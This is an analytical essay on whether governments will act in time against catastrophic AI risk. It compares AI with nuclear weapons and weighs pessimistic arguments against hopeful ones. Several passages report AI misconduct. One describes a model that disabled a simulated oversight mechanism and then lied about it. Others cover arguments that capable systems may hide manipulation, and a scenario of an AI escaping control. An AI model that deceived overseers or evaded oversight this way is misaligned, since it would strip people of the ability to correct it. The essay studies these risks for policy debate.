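# Will political leaders respond to AI risk in time? The "harder test" argument and its critics

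## The question and where it came from

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether governments will act against those risks in time. The dispute is more about politics than technology, since two people can agree on how dangerous a future AI system would be and still disagree about how political leaders will respond.

The answer affects where money and effort should go. If governments will act well unprompted, people who prepare for the danger add little and could do more good elsewhere. If they won't, much depends on whether someone has already worked out how to keep a powerful AI system under control, or drafted a law that officials can use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI, gave this as a reason for studying policymakers in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*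 (2013). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of intellectual work.) Governments that dealt well with past dangers often had scientists and campaigners pressing them, so a past success does not by itself show that governments would have acted well without that pressure.

### What the terms mean

Political elites are the people who set, draft and enforce government policy: heads of government, ministers, legislators, senior officials and their close advisers. The term excludes company executives, although they hold much of the practical power over AI and some writers include them.

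A catastrophic AI risk is a risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. One route is misuse, in which people use AI to do the damage, and biological weapons are a common example. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to shape. The companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons.

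The other route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Small versions of this behaviour have appeared in the laboratory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about its actions. A catastrophe would require more than this: an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether all three will ever coincide, so a minister who asks for their advice can expect conflicting answers. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

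Preventive action means binding measures that governments take before a danger causes the harm they are meant to prevent, so a company's promise does not count. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). Most such arrangements were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

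A risk is legible when decision-makers who aren't specialists can grasp its nature and seriousness from evidence they can see. The cryptographer Wei Dai brought the word into the AI debate with *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Wei Dai argued that leaders are unlikely to allow the deployment of an AI system while problems they understand remain unsolved, so the greater danger lies in problems that are obscure or commonly overlooked. Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back in this way. One called the idea "the halt assumption" and saw little sign of powerful people halting anything. Their objection is a useful reminder that leaders may understand a risk and still not act on it.

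A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm and shows that much worse is possible. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as its example. The bombings destroyed two cities, but the harm was limited compared with a full nuclear war, and they made clear what the weapon could do. The essay's main concern is that nuclear arms treaties came after the bombs had been used, whereas a pause meant to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would have to come before superintelligence exists.

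Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it determines how long governments have to react. Yudkowsky and Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagree about it. When they went through Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, the first heading they came to was "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano argues that a slow takeoff would change the world sooner, not later, because AI would have large effects before superintelligence arrives. The period before superintelligence is the one that matters for governments, because officials could see those effects and still have time to act.

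### Four parts of responding in time

"Will governments respond in time?" runs several questions together, and people who answer it differently are sometimes answering different parts. It helps to take it in four:

1. Noticing the danger. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe reaches political elites.
2. Believing it. The people with power to decide treat the danger as real, and not as speculation or science fiction.
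3. Acting on it. They adopt binding measures and accept the cost.
4. Acting well enough before a point of no return. The measures work, and they take effect while they can still change the outcome.

The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, used a similar sequence for group decisions in general. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. In this sequence, a group can miss a problem in advance and still catch it on arrival. That may be soon enough for a failing harvest but may not be for loss of control, which is why the deadline belongs in the fourth part above.

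A government has to get all four parts right, so even if its odds on each one are moderately good, its overall odds are lower. If, for illustration, each part had a four-in-five chance of going right once the earlier ones had, all four would go right about 41 percent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because governments do not always need to believe in a danger to reduce it. A law meant to protect jobs or keep secrets from a rival country could also slow dangerous AI.

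By 2026 the first part had become hard to dispute, at least for governments that follow the United Nations. In July a UN panel of 40 scientists published its first assessment of AI. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said science could not yet rule out catastrophe from more capable AI, whether the systems acted alone or malicious people used them (United Nations, 2026). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

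Leaders who know about a risk must still decide when to act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel described the danger of waiting more sharply, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. Officials can therefore behave reasonably at every step, asking for better evidence and then for better-designed rules, and still act too late.

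### Muehlhauser's question

Luke Muehlhauser's short LessWrong post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) was an early and influential statement of the problem. Muehlhauser, who led MIRI, asked whether the world could trust its elite decision-makers to handle human-level AI, and whatever came after it, without the "special efforts" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. He counted corporate as well as government leaders among the elites.

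The post gave four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed AI would arrive soon had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled other important issues badly, including the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive rather suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

These are not equally strong. The first two are about belief, and neither is specifically about politicians. They show that being intelligent or close to the subject does not guarantee concern, which is some reason to expect no better of a busy minister. The third bears most directly on governments, but it lists only failures. Estimating a failure rate would also require counting the dangers that governments handled so well that few people remember them. The fourth is a claim about technology. If it is right, it weakens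 any case for optimism, because even competent institutions need time. Muehlhauser presented all this as rough thinking, alongside an argument for hope that he did not endorse, and asked readers for historical cases that might help.

Muehlhauser's follow-up, *Elites and AI* (15 June 2013), answered the original question with "probably not" and collected opinions that he and two MIRI interns had come across. Muehlhauser warned that the collection represented no particular group and was not strong evidence of what is true. One reader called the sample "very locally biased", and another pointed out that a pessimistic remark from Yudkowsky was about whether competing AIs could be safe, not whether governments would manage AI properly. None of the people quoted held political office. The collection is worth little as a poll, but it shows where people disagreed, and two of those disagreements have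 lasted.

The economist James Miller and Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, disagreed about incentives. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing to build superhuman AI slowly, which is safer, or quickly. If the United States expects China to go slowly, going quickly gives it a much better chance of being first, at some extra risk to the world. If it expects China to go quickly, going slowly means probably losing. So it goes quickly in either case, China reasons the same way, and both run a risk they would both have preferred to avoid. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Salamon was more hopeful because nobody profits if AI kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had got the atomic bomb first.

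Salamon's point is true but doesn't fully answer Miller's. In Miller's story, neither side wants the catastrophe, but each accepts a larger chance of it because the winner would keep the prize for itself. The story does depend on rivals who value winning more than avoiding the added danger and who cannot enforce an agreement to go slowly. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", but did not explain why.

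Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about how much warning there would be. Christiano expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI broadly competitive with humans was coming, and expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as it did. He thought people would practise on slightly easier control problems, with slightly lower stakes, before facing each harder one. They would also have commercial reasons to solve these problems, since a system is worth less to its owners if they cannot control it. Wei Dai thought capability and control could both progress steadily until some AI crossed a threshold of intelligence and escaped. Mainstream elites might then join a "last-minute scramble" to slow things down, probably too late to matter. In that scenario governments notice, believe and act, and fail only at the fourth part.

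Muehlhauser sounded less certain in public than "probably not" suggests. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2014) wondered whether the study of AI risk was where research on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had been by 1980. If so, the problem might soon prove easier than pessimists feared. Or it might be where climate science had been by 1975, when a few scientists had an initial case but there was no consensus. By 2014, MIRI had also begun to look at how policymakers had handled earlier dangers.

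In 2013, all of this concerned a technology that did not yet exist. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how AI has gone from only answering questions or generating text a few years ago to writing computer code and increasingly acting with little human supervision. Frontier AI has since caused real incidents, and legislators and candidates for office argue about what to do with it.

### Three positions

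The harder-test argument is that AI lacks the features that made nuclear danger manageable. AI danger is less visible, more profitable to ignore and less well understood, so governments that struggled with easier cases will probably fail this one. The argument for hope is that AI danger will produce visible warning signs, that elites act on such signs, and that their measures will be enough. The adaptation view is that both sides are wrong to ask for exceptional measures in advance, because ordinary regulation, resilience and the ability to respond quickly matter more.

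The first two positions both judge governments by whether they act before a catastrophe, but disagree about whether they will. The answer depends on how clearly leaders can see the danger while there is still time, and whether those who see it will give up the money and military advantage that AI offers. The adaptation view differs from both on whether societies can recover from AI's failures and learn from them. If they can, a late but competent government response is good enough, but it is not if a single failure could be permanent.

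## Why AI is said to be a harder test than nuclear weapons

People who wanted governments to take AI seriously often compared it with nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) collected examples. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI version of the agency that regulates American nuclear power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons on matters from arms agreements to domestic safety rules.

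The harder-test argument uses the same comparison to reach a gloomier conclusion. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Nuclear danger had features that made it manageable. For example, leaders could see what the bomb did, and inspectors could count the materials it needed.
2. AI lacks most of those features.
3. Even with those advantages, governments managed nuclear danger only narrowly.
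4. Governments that barely coped with an easier problem will probably fail at a harder one of the same kind.

The conclusion is that governments will probably not take preventive action on AI in time.

People who make the argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The argument raises two questions for historians: how narrowly governments escaped nuclear disaster, and whether a poor record on one danger predicts a poor record on the next. The rest of the argument depends on how AI and nuclear weapons compare.

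*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* presents an early version of the argument as a story. Elite scientists in a thinly disguised America spend years warning that a new technology is the gravest threat humanity has faced. The narrator grants that policymakers dealt well with a smaller problem, the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the atmosphere, but admits to being "a bit cynical" when asked whether the political system responded effectively to the new technology.

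### Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky lists "obvious reasons" why AGI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy or improve themselves. Scientists know how they work and can calculate how powerful one will be before setting it off. The materials and factories needed to make them are fairly easy to spot, and the process that makes one bomb does not let its owner immediately deploy 100,000 more. A realistic full exchange between two nuclear powers would not kill everyone.

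Other items on the list concern how people treat nuclear weapons. Politicians take them seriously, countries have imperfect but sensible plans for them, and there aren't dozens of venture-backed companies trying to scale up private arsenals. Yudkowsky also recalls that someone on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicists took the worry seriously and ruled the disaster out by a wide margin, using a calculation they understood how to do. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

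The long list makes the gap look wider than it is, because several items restate the fact that physicists understood the bomb. The items about people could also stop being true sooner than the others, since politicians and scientists can change their minds in a few years.

Yudkowsky makes much of the argument through an analogy. He asks us to imagine nuclear bombs that produced "streams of gold", and more gold the higher their owners turned them up, until at some unpredictable setting they ignited the atmosphere. Every owner would have a reason to turn theirs up a little further. Yudkowsky wrote that three changes would bring AGI "somewhere in the realm of nukes". More powerful AGI would have to produce no more wealth than weaker AGI. It would have to consist entirely of hardware, with no software that people could keep making more efficient. The button that destroyed the world would also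 have to be clearly labelled.

Yudkowsky does not think better politicians would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online question-and-answer session from September 2021, a participant asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. Yudkowsky answered that the reasons were technical. Even if a few leading projects or major governments cooperated, he said, somebody else would build AGI between three months and two years later, and nobody knew how to make an AGI that was both safe and powerful enough to prevent this. The participant replied that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI sounded like a coordination problem. That seems right, because a limit that governments could enforce everywhere would buy time for the technical work. Yudkowsky's pessimism about the technology therefore rests partly on pessimism about politics.

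### What leaders can see and what experts know

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". The atomic bomb had a visible effect from the start, which Panda's background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) illustrates by comparing two attacks. In March 1945, more than 300 American bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiaries, killing more than 100,000 people. That August, one aircraft carrying one bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and the US government told the world how it had done so. Panda suggests that AI may instead improve by steps while companies and armies adopt it, much as they adopted electricity and aviation.

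If so, leaders would have no single shocking demonstration like Hiroshima to learn from, but they would see smaller effects over many years and have more time to respond. The lack of such a demonstration is most dangerous if progress looks gradual and then crosses a hidden threshold, as Wei Dai feared in 2013.

Some AI dangers are already visible. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) opens with this decision. The same month, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. A minister can understand a cyberattack or an engineered disease without any theory of an AI system's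 goals. The contrast with the bomb has therefore become fairly weak for misuse, but it remains strong for loss of control, where the evidence a minister can see comes mostly from laboratory tests of systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear inspectors also base their checks on a known threshold, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. The Peace Research Center Prague (2024) puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. But a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target", because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount.

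Suppose a treaty caps the compute for any one model, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would once have taken eight times as much compute as the treaty allows. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, each time denying companies that had obeyed the rules some of the compute they had been allowed to use. Panda adds that a model's abilities also depend on the quality of the data, the training methods and the design of the system.

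A government could set its threshold by testing what a model can do, but the tests are not good enough yet. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult. Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons in what leaders can know, the lack of a threshold looks the hardest to fix.

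Experts agreed about what the atomic bomb did once a test had shown that it worked. Before then, Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had predicted that it would never explode, even though he had taught physics and chemistry. No single test could settle the dispute about whether people could lose control of AI, because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet.

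Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable likewise described the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as "certain and comparatively well-understood", and the risks of AI as uncertain, changing and spread more widely across military and civilian life. They also said that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules. But nuclear experts agreed far more about the effects of a nuclear explosion than about what to do with the weapon. Panda notes that they still argue about how deterrence works and whether anyone can control escalation. Governments made nuclear policy for eighty years without settling those questions, so disagreement among experts doesn't have to stop them from acting on AI.

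### Who profits and who owns it

A more capable AI model can bring its owner a large income, whereas an extra warhead brought none. According to the roundtable report, current investment in AI data centres is over $400 billion, compared with under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

Profit does give companies some reason to keep their systems under control, as Christiano argued in 2013. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who took part in the 2021 discussion, made a similar case. He said that nobody powerful wants unsafe AI, and that none of the specific, valuable things people want from AI require unsafe behaviour. Yudkowsky had given a reason to doubt this earlier in the session, when he told another participant that many developers seemed eager to build a dangerous system because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. Profit is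 therefore most dangerous when developers cannot tell at what point AI becomes fatal. If they could, they would stop before reaching it, however much money they stood to make.

Nuclear technology also had profitable uses, and diplomats bargained with them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to seek them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. The bargain depended on sharing reactors without sharing bombs. That is harder with AI, because the general ability that makes a model useful to a business may also make it dangerous. Panda calls a similar bargain for AI "a tall task".

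Governments paid for, built and kept nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. The work spans tens of firms and countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Roundtable participants complained that Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project hides this difference, since the US government is not the main builder of AI systems and cannot manage them through central secrecy.

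It is less clear that private ownership makes the test harder, since it could help governments as well as hinder them. Governments that owned nuclear weapons had to restrain themselves, because no higher authority could. AI companies are subject to the law of the countries they work in, and participants pointed to existing corporate and tort law (which lets injured people sue for damages) as one way to influence them. But companies can lobby against new laws, and a government that sees them as national champions may not want to slow them down.

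### Materials, copies and inspection

Physicists on the Manhattan Project already knew that no essential secret would keep the bomb from spreading. Instead, the difficulty of getting the materials slowed its spread. Panda counts just two isotopes suitable for the core of a weapon, although inspectors also guard against uranium-233. Even a country that knows exactly how a bomb works needs one of these isotopes to build it.

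Software has no such protection once it leaves its owner's control. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing the code for an AGI that becomes lethal when its owner adds enough computing power. In his scenario, China and Russia decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies. Copying matters so much to the argument because every holder of the code has to show restraint, and one failure is enough to cause disaster. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) makes a similar but milder claim, that containing AI would be difficult or impossible, especially as open-source models spread.

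One reply is that training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments can track and restrict these chips much as they do fissile material. Yudkowsky has conceded that a narrow supply chain might make AI chips easier to control.

Governments can use chips to limit who can build a frontier model. Chips give them much less control over a finished model, because running a copy takes far less computing than training the original. The limit also weakens as algorithms improve, and the Peace Research Center Prague warned that export controls could soon become outdated for this reason. Governments that want to control AI through chips, as they control nuclear weapons through uranium, therefore have to act before the dangerous model exists. Proponents of the harder-test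 argument say governments will not act that early.

AI advances may also be harder to detect. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. A new training method releases no such particles, and Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, doubts that anything equivalent will reveal a breakthrough in AI.

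Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to have some view into each other's data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in a building and estimate how much computing it can do, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. An IAEA inspector has the easier job of checking that none of a country's nuclear material has gone missing.

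Even good detection did not convince everyone in the nuclear case. Some senior American officials refused to accept that their monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence, and Panda writes that President Truman appeared to doubt the spread of the bomb well after 1949. A rival's unexplained success in AI will leave more room for doubt than a radioactive cloud did.

### Whether anyone survives the first failure

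The world survived the first use of nuclear weapons and could learn from it, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. In a 2023 interview, *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, he said that researchers could work out how to align AI, meaning make it reliably pursue what people intend, if they had 50 years and "unlimited free retries". Scientists normally start out too optimistic, try things that fail and gradually learn why the problem is hard, but he argued that with superintelligence this process would kill everyone before it was finished.

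Developers train a model by marking some of its outputs as bad and adjusting it to produce fewer of them. According to the "harder test" argument, they can do this safely only while the model is too weak to deceive them or do serious harm. They then make it more capable and hope that the good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky expects that it won't, because a more capable system can find, and hide, ways to manipulate people that the earlier training never covered. Developers also couldn't train away an output that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to mark it as bad.

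Several participants in the 2021 discussion disagreed. One thought it very unlikely that a system would appear to follow human values and then suddenly switch at some level of power, and expected signs beforehand. This participant argued that developers would have to fix deep faults early because a system that had them would not be useful. Omohundro proposed never deploying a system without mathematically proven limits on its behaviour. Developers would start with very strict limits and relax them slowly. Yudkowsky replied that the things people can prove about a neural network, such as limits on its rounding errors, have nothing to do with whether it is trying to harm anyone.

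AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that clearly favors the objectors. Developers can test an AI model thousands of times at low stakes and then make the next one slightly more capable, but no government could fight a small nuclear war to see how escalation works. How much this helps depends on whether weak systems behave like strong ones. The experiment in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it partly supports both sides. It was an early sign of the kind the objectors expected, but it also involved the concealment that Yudkowsky predicted.

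This matters more than any other difference between AI and the bomb. If people can survive and learn from the first serious failures, governments can later repair the damage caused by a missing threshold or a poor inspection system. Otherwise, governments have to get everything right in advance, which they have rarely had to do with nuclear weapons.

### Which premises hold up in late 2026

The claim that AI lacks the features that helped leaders respond to nuclear weapons is now too broad. Its weakest parts are now those that say politicians and scientists dismiss the danger. A UN panel has officially recorded the possibility of catastrophe, and a US senator and a US representative contributed to the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. The remaining argument is narrower but still serious. Nobody can identify the point at which a more capable model becomes too dangerous, and each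 step towards that point is profitable.

These features may also have done less to make nuclear danger manageable than the argument claims. Scarce materials plainly helped, since inspections depend on them, but it is harder to say how much safety came from everyone understanding the explosion. Panda blames the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments on misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations, all of which occurred among people who knew what the weapon did. If that is right, the difficulty of understanding AI matters less than the harder-test argument supposes, though AI companies and armies can be badly run too.

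Nuclear specialists are often cited in support of the argument, but most of them are making a different point, about which tools suit AI. Roundtable participants doubted that anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, say that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. A government could reject an IAEA for AI and still pass strict laws. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* accepts that AI lacks state control and reliable verification, and treats this as "a reason to lead". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments have already set limits on nuclear and other dangerous technologies and can do the same for AI. The starting points that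 roundtable participants found plausible were more modest, including voluntary commitments and regular meetings between experts, and few of them would count as preventive action.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons gives good reason to think that AI is a hard problem for governments, and in some respects the harder of the two, but the comparison cannot show by itself that they will fail. Yudkowsky's forecast relies on governments' past record. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance above 50 percent that a government such as the American or British one would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. The best case he could point to was the effort that the United States and the Soviet Union made to avoid nuclear war, which he took as roughly the upper limit of what governments can achieve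 together.

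## The case that governments act on dangers they can see coming

Yudkowsky's forecast depends on which past cases he picked. Pandemics and mortgage defaults make governments look hopeless, but other cases make them look fairly competent, and Muehlhauser's 2013 post included an argument built on those. Muehlhauser took its structure from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, and noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. The argument for hope has four steps:

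1. If advanced AI gives visible signals before it arrives, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. AI probably will give such signals.
3. Elites will therefore probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, they will navigate the creation of AI "just fine".

### The reasons behind each step

The post offered two precedents for the claim that elites act on visible signals. Governments took effective measures against asteroids, and they devote large resources to climate change. The climate precedent is weaker because governments can spend a lot on a problem without solving it.

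The post also argued that leaders have a stronger selfish reason to act on AI than on climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, but leaders who stop an AI from killing everyone save themselves and their own country. Information about dangers also becomes easier to get over time. One reader added that the public was already wary of AI, whereas climate campaigners first had to convince people that there was a threat.

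The case for expecting signals came from AI research up to 2013. New ideas usually took years of small adjustments. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved along smooth curves. Researchers also tested whether programs could match people at particular tasks, and programs should pass such tests more often and on a wider range of tasks as AI approached human ability. People could track how good AI was at improving its own design. That ability is probably as hard to build as general AI, so it is unlikely to arrive early and surprise everyone. Finally, the researchers who built advanced AI would probably understand why it worked.

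The post gave less support for the claim that the measures would be enough. It suggested that leaders who can't judge AI research could look for simple marks of expertise, such as a Nobel prize. The designs that are easiest to build might also make it easy to adjust how readily an AI acts on its own. Early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and rivals might avoid an arms race. Choosing advisers by their prizes is the most practical of these suggestions, but it works only when the best experts agree, and they disagree about loss of control.

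### Sinick, Christiano and Salamon

*Elites and AI* quoted several people who were more hopeful than Muehlhauser. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that people's ability to avert bad outcomes had surprised him. Only two nuclear weapons had ever struck a city, though the world had more than 10,000, and assassins killed political leaders far less often than one might expect. He also pointed out that an AI catastrophe would kill people alive now, so even leaders who care nothing about the distant future have a reason to prevent it.

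Sinick believed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that rational people are the most likely to notice AI risk and work to reduce it. He gave no evidence for this, and rational people can still behave badly as a group. A reader cited Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who found that the politicians he met were "invariably thoughtful, well-meaning people" but spent 90 percent of their effort on beating the other party.

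Sinick also expected people to check for risks more thoroughly than in the past. He thought physicists had dismissed, without much double-checking, the worry that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Readers replied that the physicists had settled the question by calculation before the first test, which weakens his evidence that checking has improved.

Christiano's hope depended more on developers than on politicians. He expected developers to practise on easier control problems first, and he also thought their commercial incentives would shift. While their control methods were not quite satisfactory, they would gain about as much from improving them as from making AI more capable, and if control became very poor, they would gain more from fixing it. Christiano compared this to a robotic control system, which corrects an error more strongly as the error grows.

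This would greatly reduce what governments have to do, but it would correct only the faults that owners notice. An AI that does useful work while hiding its goals does its owner no harm until it acts on them. Christiano did not think success was guaranteed, and the same document listed what could go wrong.

Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher, said that superhuman AI would emerge in a world where "we make a mess out of everything". Salamon replied that AI was probably not close and that people would have thought about it much more by the time it came.

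Miller answered her other point, that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, by imagining a racehorse called Recursive Darkness. The horse's odds look too poor to justify a bet until the bettor reads that the world will end if it loses. The bettor then stakes everything, because the lost money won't matter if the world ends. An investor who thinks this way ignores every outcome in which AI kills everyone and considers only the profit in the others.

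The best precedent in the collection came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who was otherwise gloomy about new technology. The United States gave up developing biological weapons without demanding anything in return. According to Joy, it did so because the weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. The government acted in advance on the danger of easy copying, which is also the feature of AI that Yudkowsky finds most frightening.

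It is only a partial success, however. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme of about 50,000 people, as Shulman recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. American companies also had no large civilian business in biological weapons to lose.

### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, stated a similar hope as a general rule, writing that when we "can see a slow-moving disaster coming, we find a way to avoid it". He applied this to AI in a phone interview for *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”*. Adams thought the Singularity, the point at which AI far exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world, was very probable and would probably turn out all right, because "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". The reviewer added that if Adams was right, Yudkowsky and his colleagues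 would deserve much of the credit for their loud early warnings, which would mean the rule gives campaigners no reason to relax.

The idea behind it is that people who see a danger decades ahead have time to study it, invent something that reduces it and bargain over who pays. Adams emphasized invention most. *The Future?*, by the American campaign group FreedomWorks, reproduces a passage on climate change in which he credited "human resourcefulness" for every predicted global doom that never happened.

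The economist Noah Smith, quoted in The Dispatch, argues that forecasters of doom often extend a recent trend, but people react as things get worse, and their reactions slow the trend. He says this is "sometimes, though not always" enough to avoid catastrophe.

Adams gave four examples. Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but farmers improved their methods. The world avoided all-out nuclear war. It did not run out of oil, because people kept finding new ways to extract it. The US national debt did not destroy the country's economy.

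The food example is a good case of a failed forecast. According to ACOUP's *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), experts expect world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough to feed that many. But farmers and families were mostly responsible for this, as companies were with oil. On debt, a reader pointed out that Adams had cited a shrinking deficit while the debt kept growing. Governments did try to prevent nuclear war, though another reader objected that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse "greatly" surprised everyone and was hardly a case of foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. The four examples show that people often adapt, but they fall far short of showing that governments take preventive action.

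False alarms make the record look better than it was, because a disaster that was never coming counts as one that people avoided. The opposite mistake is to leave out disasters that happened. Readers of the review listed tobacco, overfishing, deforestation and the African slave trade, then argued about what "fixed" means. One thought the United States had dealt with smoking reasonably well, since rules and education had cut the death toll within a few decades. Another replied that the problem wasn't fixed, because deaths worldwide were still rising at least sixty years after scientists learned that smoking kills.

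The response to the slave trade looks quick or slow depending on the starting date. British abolitionists founded their society in 1787 and ended the trade in the British Empire twenty years later. But Europeans had been shipping enslaved people across the Atlantic since the early sixteenth century, and the harm was obvious from the beginning. Adams's law sets no deadline, so even a very late solution can count as evidence for it, whereas action to prevent a permanent loss of control has to come before the loss occurs.

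Some dangers seem to grow slowly until they suddenly speed up. A character in a Hemingway novel goes bankrupt gradually and then suddenly, and Conversable Economist's *The Hemingway Law of Motion* (2015) discusses how far the phrase applies to other problems. It cautions that people can use the pattern as an excuse to act before there is evidence, because they can nearly always find a reason for concern. Anyone who expects a sudden change therefore needs to explain why it will happen. For AI, the usual explanation is that AI systems will begin to speed up AI research, so that decades of gradual progress end in a few months or years of very fast progress.

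Adams could have replied that a disaster like that is not slow-moving, or that nobody really saw it coming. If he could say this after every disaster, nothing would count against the law. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who forecast disasters may tend to assume everyone else will fail to act, and so underrate the response. That is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic about AI, but it doesn't guarantee that leaders will respond in time.

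### Warnings without action

Muehlhauser did not find the argument for hope very comforting. His first reason was that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning.

Before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the *Houston Chronicle* had reported that a major hurricane would strand 250,000 people there, and the local *Times-Picayune* had pointed out that the levees were inadequate. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, adds that in 2001 the Federal Emergency Management Agency had named such a hurricane as one of the three most likely catastrophes facing the country. Anyone can understand the danger of a flood, and the officials responsible for disasters had both noticed this one and believed in it, but the city still flooded.

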